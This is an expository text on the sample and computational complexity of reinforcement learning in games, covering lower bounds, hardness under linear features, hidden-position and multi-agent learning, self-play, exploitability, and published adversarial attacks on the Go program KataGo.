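When chance is involved, one trial of a move is not enough to learn what it does. R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, treats a move as known once the player has tried it m times, for a suitably large m. It assumes that all other moves lead to the highest possible payoff and computes an optimal policy for this optimistic model of the game. If that policy rarely reaches unknown moves, the model is accurate wherever she plays, so she does nearly as well as possible. If it often reaches them, she soon learns what they do. With S positions and A moves in each, she can make at most S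 · A · m trials of unknown moves, which limits the number of games she plays badly. The number of games and the computing time are both polynomial in the length of the list of positions.

### How many games are enough

No method can need much less than this, because some differences between moves are hard to detect. Suppose that in a game of H steps, a player earns 1 point per move while she stays in a certain position, and each move makes her leave with probability about 1/H. A move that raises this probability by α lowers her total payoff by roughly α · H². To come within ε of the best total payoff, she therefore has to detect a difference in probability of about ε/H². Detecting a difference α in a probability near 1/H takes about (1/H)/α² trials, which is H³/ε² here.

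For H = 50 and ε = 1, she has to tell a probability of 2 percent from one of 2.04 percent, which takes about 125,000 trials. With 100 positions and two moves in each, that makes 25 million trials. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the general lower bound as

S · A · H³/ε²

samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Proofs of such bounds use many MDPs that are almost the same. In the discounted version in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each one's optimal policy differs from that of a reference MDP at exactly one position. The learner has to check every position because the exception could be anywhere. These bounds count observations rather than computing steps, so they need no assumption such as P ≠ NP.

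An MDP is a two-player zero-sum game in which one player has no choices, so the same lower bound applies to each player. If the players have A and B moves at each position, they need at least about S · (A + B) · H³/ε² samples. Trying every pair of moves would take a number of samples proportional to A · B, and with 100 moves each there are 10,000 pairs at each position. V-learning, an algorithm by Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Tiancheng Yu, avoids this by having each player track only how well her own moves have done at each position. The number of games it needs grows with the larger of A and B, multiplied by S, a fixed power of H and 1/ε².

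### When there are too many positions to list

In chess or Go, a learner will never see most positions, so she has to generalize from the ones she has seen. A traditional method is to describe each position by d numbers, called *features*, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. In chess, the features might be the numbers of queens, rooks and pawns on each side. The learner then needs only d weights instead of a separate value for every position. If some choice of weights gives exactly the right values, she might hope to find those weights in a number of games polynomial in d and H, however many positions there are.

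Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) that this hope is false in general. They assume that under optimal play, the value of every move is exactly a weighted sum of known features. They also give the player a simulator that she can query for the outcome of any move at any position without first reaching that position. She may still need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H.

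The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, one can choose six million directions so that any two meet at an angle between 75 and 105 degrees. In the game, each direction in such a collection is the feature list of one move, and the secret weights equal the features of one of these moves. At the start of the game, that move is worth clearly more than the others, which all have nearly the same value. Its advantage shrinks at every step and is exponentially small by the end, where the player receives her only informative payoffs. She learns almost nothing from sampling those payoffs, so she has to try an exponential number of candidates to find the secret move.

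The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it requires a game with very many moves per position. If that number is fixed, polynomially many samples are enough. The construction also relies on randomness, though only in the final payoffs. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy had shown in 2013 that without any randomness, a learner can avoid suboptimal choices in all but at most d games.

If values are linear for every policy, not just the optimal one, a player with a simulator can find a good policy using polynomially many queries and polynomial computing time.

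### Few games but no fast computation

Even when a few games contain all the information a learner needs, extracting it may take too long. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) found the first example of this gap between information and computation for learning with features. They assume that the optimal values of both positions and moves are linear in known features, that each position has only two or three moves, and that moves have no random effects, although payoffs may be random.

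Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2021 that polynomially many games are enough to learn a good policy in this setting. Their learner considers every choice of weights that fits its observations so far and plays according to the most optimistic one. Either it does as well as those weights predicted, or the result rules out many of the remaining choices. But finding the most optimistic weights that fit can take exponential time.

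Kane and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good policy in this setting unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomized algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half of the time. Few researchers believe that NP = RP, which would mean that every NP-complete problem has such an algorithm.

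The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution into a game. Each position is a setting of the formula's variables. The player sees a clause that the setting doesn't satisfy and has to flip one of its three variables. The solution satisfies this clause, so at least one of the three variables has the wrong value, and flipping it brings her closer to the solution. She gets a large payoff for reaching the solution. If time runs out first, she has only a tiny chance of a payoff, which depends on how far she is from the solution.

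The optimal value of a position depends only on the time used and the number of variables that still have the wrong value. If w and w* are the current setting and the solution, with 1 for true and −1 for false, the number of wrong variables among v is

(v − Σ w(i) · w*(i))/2.

This is a weighted sum of the known numbers w(i), with the unknown solution as the weights. Powers of the sum are weighted sums of products of several w(i), so these products can serve as features. With 100 variables, there are about four million products of up to four of them, but this count grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

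Anyone who has the formula can run this game without knowing the solution. The formula determines the clauses, and the payoffs for running out of time can be set to zero because a polynomial-time learner would almost certainly never receive a nonzero one anyway. A fast learning algorithm would therefore find the solution. This argument depends on the payoffs being random, because Wen and Van Roy's method runs in time proportional to d · H when payoffs are fixed.

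Later work tried to show that the computation takes exponential time, not just more than polynomial time. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound whose exponent is roughly the fourth root of the smaller of d and H. However, they assumed the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which extends the ordinary one to randomized algorithms. The algorithms of October 2026 refuted both versions, because an algorithm that makes no random choices also counts as a randomized one.

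The theorem is still valid as an implication, but it no longer gives a reason to believe the bound. The quasipolynomial lower bound in the 2022 paper has the same problem, but the paper's main result does not, because it assumes only NP ≠ RP. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis also holds for randomized algorithms, the conversion rule of Brunner and colleagues should restore the exponential bound with a slightly smaller exponent, such as d^0.24 instead of d^0.25.

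Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, studied the cases between assuming linear values for one policy and assuming them for all policies. They assume that values are linear for every policy in a given set, and their learner uses a simulator to look for a policy nearly as good as the best in that set. If the set contains the policies that always pick the move with the highest weighted score, the problem is NP-hard for errors of up to 0.05. Their second theorem gives an exponential bound for *softmax* policies, which choose higher-scoring moves more often but not always. That bound relies on the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it has lost its support as well.

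### Hidden positions and secret codes

Optimistic exploration solves the combination lock problem because the player sees when she has made a wrong move. Suppose instead that the game always continues for 50 steps and she learns only at the end whether every move was correct. Each failure rules out just one of the 2^50 sequences. If the correct sequence was chosen at random, she needs about 5.6 × 10^14 games on average, whatever method she uses.

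Hidden positions can also make learning computationally hard even when few games are needed. Suppose a player sees 100 random bits in each game, then bets on whether a secret subset of them, the same in every game, contains an odd or even number of ones. After betting, she sees the answer that decides the bet, which is randomly reversed 10 percent of the time. The game has only a few hundred positions because each records only the step, the latest bit and whether the count of ones in the subset so far is odd or even. If she knew the subset, she could win 90 percent of her bets with almost no computation.

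There are 2^100 possible subsets, but a few hundred games almost certainly determine the right one, because each game provides about half a bit of information. If the answers were never reversed, she could find the subset by solving a system of linear equations. Because some are reversed, she has to decode a random error-correcting code, a problem called *learning parity with noise*. An algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003 solves it in time exponential in n/log n, where n is the number of bits. Some encryption schemes rely on the assumption that no fast algorithm exists, and so does the claim that this game is hard to learn.

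Requiring observations to be informative rules out such games. The betting game fails Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi's version of this condition, because the bits look the same whether the secret count is odd or even. Under their condition, their quasipolynomial method for planning with hidden positions has a version that also learns the probabilities from experience, again in quasipolynomial time.

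### Learning against an opponent who adapts

A learner faces an ordinary MDP if the other players never change their policies. Garrido-Merchán points out that this stops being true when the other players are learning too, because a move that worked before may fail once their policies change.

An opponent who remembers a player's moves can make it infeasible for her to learn to do as well as the best fixed policy would have done against him. Suppose she makes 50 left-or-right choices that he can see, and he then decides whether to let her win. If he lets her win only when she enters his secret sequence, some fixed policy wins every game, but she needs about 10^15 games to find it. He could also refuse every time, so the value of the game is 0, which she can get without learning anything.

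Yi Tian, Yuanhao Wang, Tiancheng Yu and Suvrit Sra proved in 2021 that matching the best policy in hindsight can require exponentially many games when the learner does not see the opponent's moves. They also found an algorithm that aims for the value of the game instead. After K games, its total shortfall from that value is at most about K^(2/3), so its average shortfall per game goes to zero.

In 2022 Qinghua Liu, Wang and Chi Jin asked when a learner can go further and exploit a weak opponent. If the opponent reveals his policy after each game, the learner can compete with the best policy in hindsight, provided she compares herself with only a few policies or he has only a few to choose from. With neither restriction, she may need exponentially many games. If he never reveals his policies, the problem can be hard even with both restrictions. These lower bounds on the number of games don't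 depend on P ≠ NP.

### When everybody learns at once

A simple kind of learning works well when players repeat a single-round game. A player's *regret* is the difference between what the best single move would have earned over all past rounds and what she earned. If every player's average regret goes to zero, the combinations of moves they have played approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) explains. To reach a correlated equilibrium in Aumann's stronger sense, the average amount each player could have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time she made it must also go to zero. Low average regret of the ordinary kind is enough for near-optimal play in a two-player zero-sum game, which is why the method that solved limit hold'em works.

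Reaching a Nash equilibrium is harder. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied *uncoupled* adjustment, in which each player knows her own payoffs and sees how the others play but does not know their payoffs. They proved that no smooth rule of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The obstacle is missing information, so unlimited computing power would not help. Three years later they showed that rules with memory and random experiments can succeed, but these rules amount to trial-and-error search. In 2010 Hart and Yishay Mansour proved that any uncoupled procedure can take time exponential in the number of players to reach an exact equilibrium.

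Games with several steps are hard even for players who want only small regret. Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade proved in 2023 that no polynomial-time algorithm, run independently by all the players, guarantees them small regret in every such game, unless PPAD-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms. The result holds even if the designer of the algorithm knows the game. If the game is unknown, the players may need to play it a number of times exponential in the number of players, even with unlimited computing power.

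To see why, suppose that each game consists of many rounds of the same small payoff table, and that the players have learned for T games. In hindsight, a player could have watched the others for the first few rounds of each game, worked out which of their T combinations of policies they were using, and played a best reply from then on. A few rounds are enough if T is only polynomial. If her regret is small, even this policy would not have earned her much more, so the players must have been close to a Nash equilibrium of the small table in many rounds. Independent learners with small regret would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem.

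V-learning avoids this obstacle by aiming only for a coarse correlated equilibrium at the end of training. Its final policy uses shared random numbers to choose, at every step, which earlier game's behaviour to imitate, so watching the others in the early steps no longer reveals what they will do later. This policy can be a mixture of exponentially many combinations of policies, but a program can run it quickly. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* has the same goal for discounted games of unlimited length, using policies that change over time.

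### Strong play from self-play

The best-known game programs learn by playing against themselves. In AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, a neural network estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead, and it usually finds better moves than the network alone. The program plays itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

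AlphaZero's training resembles policy iteration, because each round is meant to improve the current policy. But policy iteration checks every position and uses exact values, while AlphaZero estimates values and evaluates only a tiny fraction of positions. Some idealized forms of self-play converge to an optimal policy in two-player zero-sum games. In *fictitious play*, for example, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the other's play so far. A program that learned to beat only its latest version could instead cycle through strategies, such as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

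Solved games show how far a program trained by self-play can be from perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four and compared its moves with those of an exact solver. It chose an optimal move 78.5 percent of the time, but it made mistakes in all 60 test games, with the first coming within the first two moves on average. It found an optimal move in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random play.

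They also tested Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square of a rectangular board along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. A strategy-stealing argument proves that the first player can win on any board with more than one square. On square boards, where the winning policy is simple, the program played perfectly in the games they examined. On a 10 by 11 board, it found a winning move less than half the time when one existed, and it typically made a mistake on the first move.

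When Kong and colleagues added the solver's choices to the training signal, the program played all 60 test games on that Chomp board perfectly. In Connect Four, its share of optimal moves rose to 84.9 percent, but it still made at least one mistake in every game. Longer training might help, but ordinary self-play provides no way to tell when the mistakes have stopped. The researchers could count them only because they already had an exact solution.

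### Exploitability

A policy's *exploitability* measures how much it can lose to an opponent who knows it and replies as well as possible. For a pair of policies in a two-player game, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

½ · [(best reply to his policy − her payoff) + (best reply to her policy − his payoff)],

where "best reply" stands for the payoff of the best reply. This is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. For a single policy in a zero-sum game, exploitability is the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its worst opponent.

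In the small poker game with one high and one low card, for example, a first player who never bluffs has an exploitability of 1/3 of a chip, which is the whole value of the game. But against an opponent who always calls, she earns 1/2 of a chip on average, more than an optimal policy would. Someone who tested her only against that opponent would conclude that she plays better than optimally.

A high win rate against many opponents does not prove that a policy is optimal. Suppose a program plays Go perfectly, except that it resigns if its opponent plays one particular series of ten moves. An opponent choosing at random from about 200 legal moves each turn would play that series roughly once in 10^23 games. The program would beat almost everybody, but anyone who knew the series could beat it every time. Even 1,000 wins in a row against one opponent only show, with 95 percent confidence, that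 the program loses fewer than 0.3 percent of games against that opponent.

In a small game, a computer can find the best reply to a policy exactly, using the sequence form if the game is like poker. In larger games, researchers search for strong attacks on the policy. The success of the best attack they find gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attack may exist. Even if every attack they try fails, only a proof, such as a weak solution of the game, can show that the policy isn't exploitable.

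*PokaiTrainer* (2026) applied such an attack to programs for competitive Pokémon, in which both players choose moves at the same time. At every decision, the attacker learns the program's probability of choosing each move and picks the move that does best against those probabilities according to a fixed evaluation. One program that was competitive with a set of fixed opponents lost to this attacker in every mode of play. Against another program, the attacker gained an average of 0.117 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the program always chose its most likely move, but only 0.0004 when it chose moves at random according to its calculated probabilities.

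### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program trained mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacker programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

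The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, about 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack and trained a second attacker. It lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then captures the ring. KataGo seems not to detect the danger to the ring until it is too late.

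The ring attack won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72 percent of its games against the attack. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer. But the attacking programs play Go badly and lose even to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Ranking players by their results against one another would miss a weakness of this kind.

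KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat it with variations on the same idea. One won 56 percent of games against the strongest network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

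Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the superko rule forbids it. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input included which moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

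For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine rounds. The final KataGo nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defence, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks.

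The failure of the third defence suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose, so it may never learn how to judge them. Training on more examples helps with those examples, but large rings can take a vast number of forms. What KataGo learned about one form did not reliably carry over to others, whereas amateurs quickly learn to defend against all of them.

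Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a public match in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). But Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, which KataGo estimated was worth about 18 points and a 99 percent chance of winning, and KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting territory, not by using a ring attack. The match provides little evidence of how they would fare on equal terms, although KataGo had previously dominated professionals who had the same advantage.

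Former world champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that humans can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he explains that people first built weak programs to confuse the strong ones, then found that humans could copy them, sometimes even after giving the strong program a nine-stone advantage. This was a livestream remark, not a controlled test, but it fits what Wang and colleagues found when human experts copied their attack.
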